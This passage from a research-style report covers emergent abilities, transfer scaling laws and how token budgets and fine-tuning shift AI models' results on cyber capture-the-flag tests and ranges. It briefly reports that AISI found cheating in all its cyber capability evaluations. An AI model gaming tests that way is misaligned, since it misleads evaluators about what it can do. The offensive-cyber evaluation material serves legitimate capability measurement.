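The most direct evidence of real transitions comes from following one model as it trains. An induction head is a small mechanism inside a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "user kowalski" has already appeared in a log, the head makes "kowalski" more probable after the next "user". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) links the formation of these heads to an abrupt change in how well models use the text in front of them. The change did not coincide with any scheduled adjustment of the training settings, and it occurred in the same way in some small models trained on other data. Afterwards, the models were worse at predicting tokens that broke an earlier pattern, as expected if they had begun to copy.

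*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a cleaner case. Its small transformers had to label an item using two labelled examples in the prompt. For a while the network picked one of the two labels at random. Then, just as the induction heads formed, the loss fell suddenly to near zero and accuracy reached 99.99 percent. Because the loss is a continuous measure, pass-or-fail scoring did not create this jump.

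A sudden change can still be predictable. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. A researcher who knows this can estimate when the jump will come, even though performance is flat beforehand.

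*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks that occur at the same point in training across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, which a single badly chosen metric could not easily produce. But most of these studies concern small networks, and all of them track a network during training, whereas the evaluator compares finished models of different sizes. A large model may form thousands of mechanisms at different times, and their combined effect on a benchmark could be smooth.

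The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes some reported sudden jumps in ability to the choice of metric, but finds that others persist in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in the networks' internal representations. Researchers still don't know which jumps in behaviour come from a change in mechanism.

### Differences between training runs

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show how this practice can itself create a jump in performance. They trained small transformers many times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. For one task, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each size.

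At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The invented figures below show why a single run is misleading. They assume that a successful model scores 90 percent and a failed one 5 percent.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
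|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden leap in ability at some size, and another researcher who does the same may see it at a different size.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so the scoring did not create them. They also found a real minimum size. Models with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a single series of models can jump at a size well above the smallest that could have learned the skill.

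Zhao and colleagues used small Qwen2.5 models because training a large language model 80 times would cost too much. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and trained the models further on a mix of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mix. With 10 percent MMLU questions, some of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero, and the rest scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around 25 percent or higher.

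This experiment mainly shows when a model learns to answer in the right format, since a model that scores near zero isn't even guessing properly. The most useful result for the evaluator is that, across the 80 runs, the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth hump, while the loss on MMLU formed separate groups. A normal training loss may therefore give no sign that a particular run has missed an ability.

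Larger models can also fail more completely. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong one. Nearly all the three-layer models scored around 70 percent on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. An ordinary test whose sentences fit both rules would not have revealed these failures.

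### Whether the ability is new in kind

Krakauer and colleagues object that this evidence about scores is not enough to call an ability emergent. In physics and biology, the word means that a system has organised itself so that a simpler description can predict what it does. Engineers, for example, predict the flow of water from its pressure and volume, without tracking each molecule. Krakauer and colleagues would ask researchers to find a comparable simplification inside a language model and show that the model uses it.

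One account of emergence lists five conditions, at least some of which should hold: the network acquires a new internal organisation as it grows; goes through a rapid change, like water freezing; compresses what it has learned and works with the compressed form; finds new basic elements for building its representations; and can use what it learned on one task for another. A jump in the score is neither required nor sufficient. A computer program that works only once its last line is in place also improves suddenly, but nobody would say that a new property had emerged from it.

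One candidate is a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues consider the case unproven because a later study described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and because there is only weak evidence that the network relies on the representation.

Others doubt that the abilities are new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes an earlier study in which Sheng Lu and colleagues concluded that supposedly emergent abilities combine memory, knowledge of language and the use of examples in the prompt. Each of these could improve steadily until the three together are enough for a task.

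If a model reads network alerts using a general picture of how computers connect, it has a fair chance of working on a network it has never seen. If it relies on memorised examples, its score may collapse there. A test on unfamiliar networks might distinguish the two cases, but how suddenly the ability appeared does not.

### What an evaluator can check in advance

The easiest check is to score the present models continuously as well as by pass or fail. For a written answer, the evaluator can measure the probability of each correct token, and for a job in several steps, she can count the steps completed. She needs access to the model's probabilities, which suppliers of closed models may not give, and she must compare each result with the score expected from guessing. She should also vary the prompt and score groups of questions separately, since an average can hide improvement in one group.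 Even a continuous score may only start improving late, as the probability of the correct option did in Du and colleagues' exam questions.

Running each task many times can reveal an ability while successes are still rare. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 100 attempts will most likely record no successes. About 3,000 attempts are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. After 100 straight failures, an evaluator can conclude only that the true success rate is probably below 3 percent, and a rate of 1 percent may already be useful to an attacker who can retry freely. Weak abilities are harder to detect on multiple-choice tests, because a model can also answer correctly by guessing. With four options per question, a test needs about 7,500 questions for a true score of 26 percent to be two standard errors above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

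Training a model several times with different random seeds helps to distinguish a missing ability from an unlucky run. If a fifth of runs at some size would succeed, three runs will all fail about half the time, and ten runs will all fail about a tenth of the time. Only small models are cheap enough to train repeatedly. A buyer will get one frontier model from one run, so she can learn from the small models that luck matters for a task, but not how her own model turned out.

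The tested models also have to fall on both sides of the suspected threshold. In Steele and Katz (2026), *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, four models had to combine facts from several documents, for example to guess a password from a relative's name and year of birth. Each model got 15 such problems, so one more success raised its score by almost 7 points. A fitted curve put the threshold at about 50 billion active parameters, but the tested models had at most 13 billion. The curve also depended on one larger model from earlier literature, and Steele and Katz call the estimate highly speculative. In the same tests, a newer model with 8 billion parameters did much better than an older one with 13 billion.

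Fine-tuning goes further than the other checks, because it can give a forecast even when every available model is at chance. Snell and colleagues noticed that models fine-tuned on a task begin to improve at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the starting point further towards weak models. They fine-tuned copies of a model on different amounts of data and described the score as

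score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score before any improvement, A is the slope afterwards and E is the loss at which improvement begins. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

with k, α and C fitted to the results. To forecast when ordinary models will begin to improve, they reduced D to the handful of examples in a normal prompt.

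They fitted the formula to copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved at different points in its training, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Using all the copies, they predicted the loss at which improvement starts to within 0.1 on all four benchmarks. They then removed the most advanced copies to see how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU, it worked with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model to improve. The factor was 3.9 on school mathematics, 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

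The tolerance of 0.1 is wide, because the re-fitted Chinchilla formula has loss falling by only 0.11 between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. A forecast could therefore count as successful and still be wrong by almost a factor of ten in compute. Many of the actual errors were much smaller. The mathematics forecasts included one failure between two successes, which Snell and colleagues attributed to noise.

The researchers also tried the method on a harder case, a set of difficult programming problems of which Meta's Llama 2 models solved only 0.04 to 0.16 percent. They forecast that models in this family would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast, because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters.

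The evaluator could use this method on network alerts if she had at least a few hundred labelled examples and an open family of models trained in the same way as the one she expects to buy. It may not work for models trained by distillation or for agents that must combine many skills. Snell and colleagues also do not know why fine-tuning moves the starting point. If a developer increases training compute from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in one step, the new model is beyond the range over which Snell and colleagues could forecast any of their four benchmarks.

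## Estimating transfer to a specialised field

An evaluator who can accurately forecast a model's general test scores must still estimate how well it will do a specialised job, such as reading network logs. Transfer is the gain in one field that comes from training on data from another. It matters most when the specialised field has little data of its own. For example, a ministry's analysts may have labelled only a few thousand alerts. Researchers measure transfer by training similar models with and without the general data and comparing their performance in the specialised field.

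### From English to Python

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much pretraining on ordinary text helps a model predict Python code. They trained transformers of many sizes in three ways. Some trained only on Python. Others trained first on 24 billion characters of mostly English text and then on Python. A third set trained first on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, and then on Python. The team varied the amount of Python and measured each model's loss on Python code outside its training data.

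They expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on 1 million characters of Python, and a new model of the same size needs 50 million characters to get there. The pretraining was then worth 49 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that when Python was scarce it followed

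D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters, and k, α and β are fitted constants. For pretraining on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python to train on, N^0.38 is about 774 and D_F^0.18 is about 9.7. The formula therefore gives 142 million characters of transferred data for pretraining on text alone, or 475 times the Python that the model trained on. The measured curves show a multiple of about 1,000, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two for a single model. For pretraining on the mix of text and other code, k was 210,000 and α was 0.096, and the formula gives 545 million characters, about four times the estimate for text alone.

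With these exponents, ten times as much Python raises the transferred data only 1.5-fold, while a model ten times larger raises it 2.4-fold, about as much as a hundred times more Python would. Models trained only on a small amount of Python soon stopped improving as they grew, but pretrained models kept improving with size on the same Python. This is good evidence that larger pretrained models can make up for scarce specialist data, though the experiments did not test how the benefit changes with the amount of pretraining text.

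Pretraining can also hurt performance. Given more than about 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models, with around a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch. Some pretrained models could not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of their size needs to learn nearly all it can. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the parameters seem to have settled into a state that further training cannot easily change. Better training settings might have fixed the problem, and it may not affect large models. A small model trained only on the task's own data is still worth trying when an organisation has plentiful data and a narrow task, such as sorting billions of network records into known types.

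Later work shows that the constants, and even their signs, depend on the field. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to models that read recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Pretraining reduced the data needed on all six tasks, but the exponent for model size was negative on every one, so the reduction was relatively larger for smaller models. An evaluator who used the exponent of 0.38 from Python would have wrongly predicted that larger models would see the larger relative reduction.

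*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds the amount of pretraining data, p, which the Python experiments had left out:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the lowest possible loss. G is the "transfer gap", which would remain even after unlimited pretraining. In a hypothetical example, A × p^−α is 0.6, G is 0.4, α is 0.2 and β is 0.3. Ten times as much pretraining data removes 22 percent of the avoidable loss, while ten times as much fine-tuning data removes 50 percent. When the transfer gap is large, a ministry gains more by paying analysts to label alerts than by waiting for a model with more pretraining.

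The evaluator can use a few fine-tuning runs to find out whether she needs more examples or a larger model. Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on 1 percent, 10 percent and all of the existing data, then repeating the run on all the data with models of different sizes. If the loss on her logs falls steeply with more examples and hardly at all with larger models, she needs more examples.

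### Lower loss, worse translation

These formulas all predict loss, but in a specialised field a model's loss can improve while its work gets worse. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found this in machine translation. They pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on web pages in English, German, French or Romanian, or on a mix of two languages. At intervals during pretraining, they fine-tuned copies to translate from English and scored the results with BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in a translation also appear in a human translation.

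When the pretraining text was half English and half the target language, more pretraining gave a lower loss and better translations. A formula with three constants, fitted to the four runs with the least pretraining, predicted the translation scores of the other runs well. When models were pretrained only on English and then fine-tuned for French on 42 million or 210 million tokens of translation examples, their BLEU scores rose at first, then fluctuated or fell as pretraining continued, even though their loss on the translation task kept falling smoothly. A forecast based only on that loss would have wrongly predicted that more English pretraining would keep improving the translations.

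Part of the reason may be that the loss is measured on each word with the correct preceding words in place, while a model that is translating has to build on its own earlier output. This doesn't explain why French suffered and German did not. Scores for English to German kept rising even when the model had pretrained only on French or only on Romanian. Both of those cases scored zero on Isik and colleagues' measure of how well the pretraining languages match the task. A poor match is therefore a warning, but it would not have been enough to predict which language pair would suffer.

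The amount of fine-tuning data also mattered. Pretraining brought little or no improvement with the full sets of translation examples, which contained 3 billion tokens for German and 21 billion for French.

For the overnight alerts, the equivalent of BLEU is the share of real intrusions that the system passes on. The evaluator or her supplier would have to fine-tune several saved copies of a model and measure that share for each. If the share fluctuates while the loss falls, the general training data is probably a poor match for her logs, and a larger training run on the same data may not help.

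### Predicting one loss from another

Fine-tuning many copies is expensive, so researchers have looked for a direct link between a model's loss on one kind of text and its loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models, 88 on each of six collections that ranged from web pages to pure computer code. They found that the two losses follow

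L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the model's loss on its training text, and E₀ is the lowest value that loss can reach. L₁ is the same model's loss on the other text. E₁ is the loss that would remain on the other text if the model had learned everything it could from its training text. K and κ are fitted constants.

When κ is above 1, equal reductions in loss on the first text bring smaller and smaller reductions on the second. Suppose E₀ is 1.8, E₁ is 1.5, K is 1 and κ is 1.5. As the loss on English falls from 2.6 to 2.3 and then to 2.0, the loss on code falls from 2.22 to 1.85 and then to 1.59, a drop of 0.36 followed by one of 0.26. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw this curve in models that had trained on web text with little or no code. They also found that the floor for transferred learning can be far above the loss that a model reaches by training directly on the target text. Adding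 compute while training on the wrong text therefore runs into a limit that the ordinary scaling law doesn't show.

On multiple-choice tests the curve often bent the other way, so later improvements in the general loss brought larger gains. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect these tests depend on rare material, which models learn late or only when they are large.

The method saves compute for a developer who switches to a new collection of text. With only eight small models trained on the new collection, it gave a scaling law that accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in loss among all 88 models. A law fitted to the eight models alone accounted for 45 to 98 percent, depending on the collection. The curves also held for models trained with 20 times more compute, up to 10^21 FLOP, which is a ten-thousandth of the evaluator's figure. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the idea to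 health records, using laws fitted to general text to predict how language models trained on the records will scale. It works only where the change of field resembles a transformation the theory covers.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models, changing one feature at a time to find what moves these curves. Changing the training text shifted the curve a lot. Changing the network design or how text is split into tokens shifted it slightly, and changing the number of parameters hardly shifted it at all. The table compares two very different designs, Llama (a transformer) and Mamba, at about 420 million parameters and 8 billion tokens. The test losses are for the correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

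| Training text | Design | Loss on general text | Loss on five tests | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

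By the 6ND rule, each of these models took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 also had the same average loss on general text, but their losses on MMLU's exam questions were 2.24 for FineWeb-Edu and 5.33 for C4. The models trained on the Pile had the lowest general loss but did much worse on MMLU than those trained on educational pages. No dataset was best for everything, since C4 gave slightly lower losses than FineWeb-Edu on HellaSwag's everyday scenes.

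Size still matters because a larger model usually gets further along its curve, but the training text determines which curve that is. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports the same for models with randomly varied designs: when they are trained on the same text, models with equal loss have similar abilities, though on some tasks a lower loss doesn't improve the result. Most of the models in both comparisons were small, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss, which the translation experiments showed doesn't guarantee useful output. Even so, an evaluator would learn more from knowing how much log data and security writing a supplier used than from a second decimal place in the compute figure. Suppliers of closed models rarely disclose this, but she can still run her own logs through any model that reports its probabilities and compare the losses per character.

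### Finance, and training further on a field's own text

Finance allows a direct comparison between specialist data and general scale. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Bloomberg trained it on 569 billion tokens, about half of them from financial documents, using about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. In Bloomberg's own tests, the model beat general models of similar size on most financial tasks.

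GPT-4 appeared in the same month as BloombergGPT, and outside estimates put its training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, over a hundred times as much as BloombergGPT's. Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two later that year in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76 percent right and BloombergGPT about 43 percent. GPT-4 was also better at judging the tone of financial news. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements, scoring about 61 to GPT-4's 57.

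The model trained on specialist text did better than general models trained with roughly equal compute, but mostly did worse than GPT-4, which was trained with about a hundred times as much. The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because GPT-4 also had extensive post-training and may have seen some of the test questions, which were public. Neither model is current in 2026. A bank that wants a financial model now can start from a far stronger general model and train it further on financial text, so the useful question is how much that extra training adds and what it costs.

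Developers call this continued pretraining. They mix general text with the specialist text because a model trained on the specialist text alone tends to lose general abilities. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, added the mix to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B × r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

D is now the number of tokens in the additional training, and r is the share of them that comes from the specialised field. The last term shrinks as that share rises, and ε only keeps it finite when the share is zero. The team continued training Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters on code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine, using nine mixes of general and specialist text. The formula accounted for about 98 percent of the variation in loss on the specialist text. The team also fitted a version to four fields and used it to predict loss in the other two,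 after short trial runs that took about 1 percent of the compute of a normal set of experiments.

*CMR Scaling Law* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the largest share of specialist text that a training mix can contain without reducing general ability. The team took models already trained on 200 billion general tokens and trained them on 20 billion more. For financial news, regulations and company reports, the estimated limit was 29.8 percent for a model with 460 million parameters and 34.9 percent for one with 940 million. For academic papers, which made up more of the original training data, the smaller model's limit was 36.7 percent. A larger model can therefore take in specialist text faster, and a field far from the general data requires a smaller share of specialist text in the mix. The team measured ability by loss alone and did not test the models on financial tasks.

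*PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that most scaling laws for adapting a pretrained model assume a fixed amount of earlier pretraining. These laws therefore cannot show the benefit of starting from a general model trained with ten times the compute. The paper treats the pretraining budget as a variable, but tests this approach on adapting models to new languages.

Que and colleagues and Gu and colleagues also had plenty of specialist text, but a ministry may have so few logs that the model must train on them many times. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) splits the loss on new text into the loss on the training text, which keeps falling with repetition, and the gap between the two losses, which keeps growing. The loss on new text falls at first and later rises, so past some point extra compute makes the model worse on logs it hasn't seen. A total compute figure also counts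 all tokens alike, whatever their field, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that a formula that did this failed completely to predict the best mix of training data.

### Proteins

In protein models, greater scale can stop helping altogether. These models train on protein sequences, written as strings of letters that each stand for an amino acid, and learn to predict missing letters much as a language model predicts tokens. ProteinGym, a benchmark published in 2023, compares their predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein's function. The usual method predicts that a mutation is harmful if the model assigns the changed sequence a much lower probability than the original.

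In ESM-2, a family of models from Meta, the average rank correlation with the measurements rises with size to about 0.41 at 650 million parameters, then falls to about 0.40 at 15 billion. The largest model is still the best at predicting missing letters. Several much smaller models that also use a protein's three-dimensional shape or a comparison with related proteins score higher on the correlation. These results weaken the case for using compute to measure risk in biology, where a 2023 US order set a special reporting threshold of 10^23 operations. However, they cover only one use of the models, and larger models may be better at others, such as designing new sequences.

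A probable cause is that the models learn which sequences are common in nature, which is an imperfect guide to which ones are functional. A mutation may be rare because it breaks the protein or because it has seldom arisen. A model that learns the natural frequencies more exactly can get worse at telling these two cases apart.

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) trained models of seven sizes on up to 42.4 billion tokens. Loss fell steadily with more parameters and data, but in some settings it did not predict how well the models did on chemical tasks.

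The financial questions required ordinary language and arithmetic, and general training improves a model's ability with both. Network logs are an intermediate case. They contain English words, commands and addresses that appear in a general model's training data, so a better model should parse them better. But an improbable log line is not necessarily an intrusion, just as an improbable sequence is not necessarily a harmful mutation. A model that flags improbable lines could flag a clerk working at midnight before a deadline and miss a careful intruder using a stolen password.

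### Tasks outside the training data

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker doubt that general models transfer to new fields at all. They write that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". They cite no study for this claim, which they offer as the reason AI companies fine-tune commercial models on military data.

Models regularly answer questions that were not in their training data, and measuring loss on unseen text would be pointless if they couldn't. Hernandez and colleagues tested a harder case, transfer to a new field. Without any fine-tuning, their larger text-trained models could predict some Python, about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of their text. Web text contains some Python, which might have explained the result, so the team mixed in another 0.3 percent. If the stray code had explained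 everything, the effective amount of Python would have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. On the simple assumption that the effect grows in proportion to the amount of code, the original text held less than 0.1 percent Python, and most of the ability came from other text.

Small transformers have also generalised beyond their training examples. Some that Zhao and colleagues trained could add longer numbers than any in their training data. Success depended on the random seed, however, so a particular model may not have learned a general rule even if its design can learn one.

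The claim is better supported as a warning about quality. When models are trained on web text, their loss on code levels off well above what training directly on code achieves. English-only pretraining eventually damaged translation into French. Even code in a dozen other programming languages was a poor substitute for Python. Hernandez and colleagues advise training entirely on data from the field of interest where possible.

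Much of the disagreement comes down to the word "outside", which could mean any of these things for the alert job:

| What is new | Example | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The item | A log line from last night, on a familiar system | Models usually cope, and test scores measure this |
| The format or field | Logs from software that the model has never met | Partial transfer, better with related training data and some examples |
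| The rule | An attack that imitates the pattern of normal work | Old patterns may mislead, and a larger model may apply them more consistently |

Khlaaf and colleagues are wrong about the first row, partly wrong about the second, and closest to the truth about the third. A military user should also expect an opponent to change the rule.

The claim is hard to disprove for a commercial model because outsiders can't see the training data. Whenever the model succeeds at something new, a sceptic can suppose that the data contained something like it. The evaluator can get around this with a test that no training set could include. Her staff could set up new systems after the model's release, change the names and order of the fields in their logs, and carry out intrusions by methods kept out of the fine-tuning examples. If the system flags 995 of every 1,000 intrusions in the old logs and 900 of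 every 1,000 in the new ones (both figures are invented), it has transferred most of its skill but misses twenty times as many attacks.

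## Allowing for post-training and inference compute in cyber tasks

The same pretrained model can give very different results in a specialised field, depending on whether its developer trains it further and how long its user lets it work on each task. Both choices matter a great deal in cyber security, where researchers have run the same tests at different budgets and before and after extra training. Cyber security is also the field closest to the evaluator's overnight alerts, although most of the tests measure attacking rather than defending, which is her job.

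Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release.

### What the tests measure

In a capture-the-flag task, testers build a small computer system with a weakness and hide a short piece of text, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to read it. The model passes if it submits the flag. A program can check the answer, so testers can run thousands of attempts. Each task covers one kind of skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 18 tasks in a set of 70 suit a technical person with little security experience, and 8 need an expert with more than ten years of it.

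A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and is scored on the number of steps it completes, which, unlike a flag, shows partial progress. But when a model stalls, AISI cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task.

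Neither kind of test is much like reading alerts. A model that tries fifty wrong ideas before it captures a flag gets full marks, but a system that raised fifty false alarms in a night would exceed the evaluator's limit of forty. A captured flag also doesn't always demonstrate the intended skill. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

### A larger budget for the same model

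In these tests the model works as an agent. It issues a command, processes the output and selects its next step, and all of this text counts as tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to process 100 million tokens, by the rule of 2 operations per parameter per token. That is 1/500,000 of the evaluator's 10^25 FLOP.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026), examined how much such budgets matter. It used results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five models also attempted The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens. The models could submit several answers in one attempt and received feedback from the testing software on whether they had succeeded.

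On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at the cap. The other two levelled off, Anthropic's Mythos Preview (the newest of the five) at a high score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the oldest) at a low one, probably because Sonnet 4.5 lacked the ability to go further.

"Still improving" has a precise meaning here. McFadyen and colleagues calculated

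g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted a model as still improving if g was at least 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget is enough. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, one more solved attempt adds 0.28 points, so a model that solved two more attempts between 25 and 50 million tokens would pass. The finding therefore shows that the tests stopped before the curves were flat, but an evaluator cannot infer from it alone that a larger budget would raise the scores by much.

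In other fields, the same approach gave very uneven gains. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on hard mathematics problems, but going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on a set of medical conversations. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a task lets the model search, use tools and check its own work. If so, a larger budget would add little for a system given only the text of an alert, but might add more for one that can look up related records on other machines.

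The cyber results may also overstate how well the models would do the alert job. In the cyber tasks, each model learned immediately whether its answer was right, but the ministry's system is not told when it has dismissed a real intrusion. McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of this feedback on a difficult exam of expert knowledge, where repeated answers raised the score by 25 points with feedback and by 9 points without it. They did not run the cyber tasks without feedback.

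Larger token budgets also cost more. AISI paid about $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5. At that price, if the military network produces 20,000 alerts a night, using 10,000 tokens per alert would cost about $170 a night, and using a million per alert would cost about $17,000. A supplier who quotes a score should therefore state the token budget that produced it, and the evaluator should ask for the score at the budget she can afford.

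### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can improve on an older one by solving tasks that the older one never solved, by using fewer tokens, or by succeeding more often on tasks that both can solve. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its attempts.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach.
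- **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within its reach.

Requiring two successes excludes lucky ones, but it also hides weak abilities. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt will succeed at least twice in five attempts only 26 percent of the time, so the test would score it as unable to do most such tasks.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models did better on all three measures, and their gains in reach and reliability were mostly on the harder tasks. Across the other benchmarks, reach and reliability improved more consistently than efficiency. Newer models attempt harder tasks, which take more tokens, but the capture-the-flag efficiency result hardly changed when McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model could solve.

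Attackers and defenders need different measures. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so reach matters most to the attacker. A defender's system normally gets one chance to recognise an intrusion before the analyst moves on, so the defender needs reliability, specifically on tasks where it is already high.

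Unlike the rest of the study's data, the cyber data came from earlier AISI tests, outside the controlled design in which six models took the same five benchmarks with and without feedback. The two cyber tests covered different sets of models, and the cyber range was a single task, so the team left the range out of the three-way comparison. All the tests used one simple kind of agent software. Better software might raise the scores or change which models gain most from extra tokens.

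### More training for the same model

Extra training can change cyber results even when the budget stays fixed. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models, including three from the Qwen3 family, to solve capture-the-flag tasks. The original systems behind most past competitions no longer run, so the team could not record a model working on them. Instead, they collected 6,188 solutions written up by human competitors and had one copy of DeepSeek-V3, a general model, play the competitor while another played the computer. The copy playing the computer could see the human solution and sometimes gave hints. The team kept 9,464 of the resulting records as training data.

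Each model made one attempt at each of 323 tasks from three benchmarks. The training data excluded accounts from the competitions that the tasks came from. The compute figures below use the 6ND rule.

| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Solved before fine-tuning | Solved after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 20.1% | 29.1% |
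| Qwen3-32B | 6.9 × 10^24 | 22.0% | 33.4% |

The 14-billion-parameter model went from 65 solved tasks to 94. Each training record had at most 32,768 tokens, and the team went through the records twice, so the fine-tuning used at most 620 million tokens. For this model that comes to about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a fifty-thousandth of its pretraining compute. To two significant figures, the model's total training compute did not change. (This leaves out what DeepSeek-V3 used to write the records.)

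The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model also did slightly better than the ordinary 32-billion one, 75 tasks to 71, though the larger model had taken four times as much compute to pretrain. The gap is too small to show that the smaller model is better, but it does show that fine-tuning with little compute made up for about a fourfold difference in pretraining compute.

Part of the gain probably comes from learning to use the test software, since the training records followed the same format as the agent software in the tests. One model with 7 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to repair programs, solved none of the 323 tasks before this training and 54 after it. A model that could repair programs probably already had some useful security knowledge. The cause of the gain may not matter to a buyer, since a system that cannot operate its tools is useless. But the gain might not carry over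 to other tools, and all three benchmarks consisted of capture-the-flag tasks. Zhuo and colleagues did not test work such as reading alerts.

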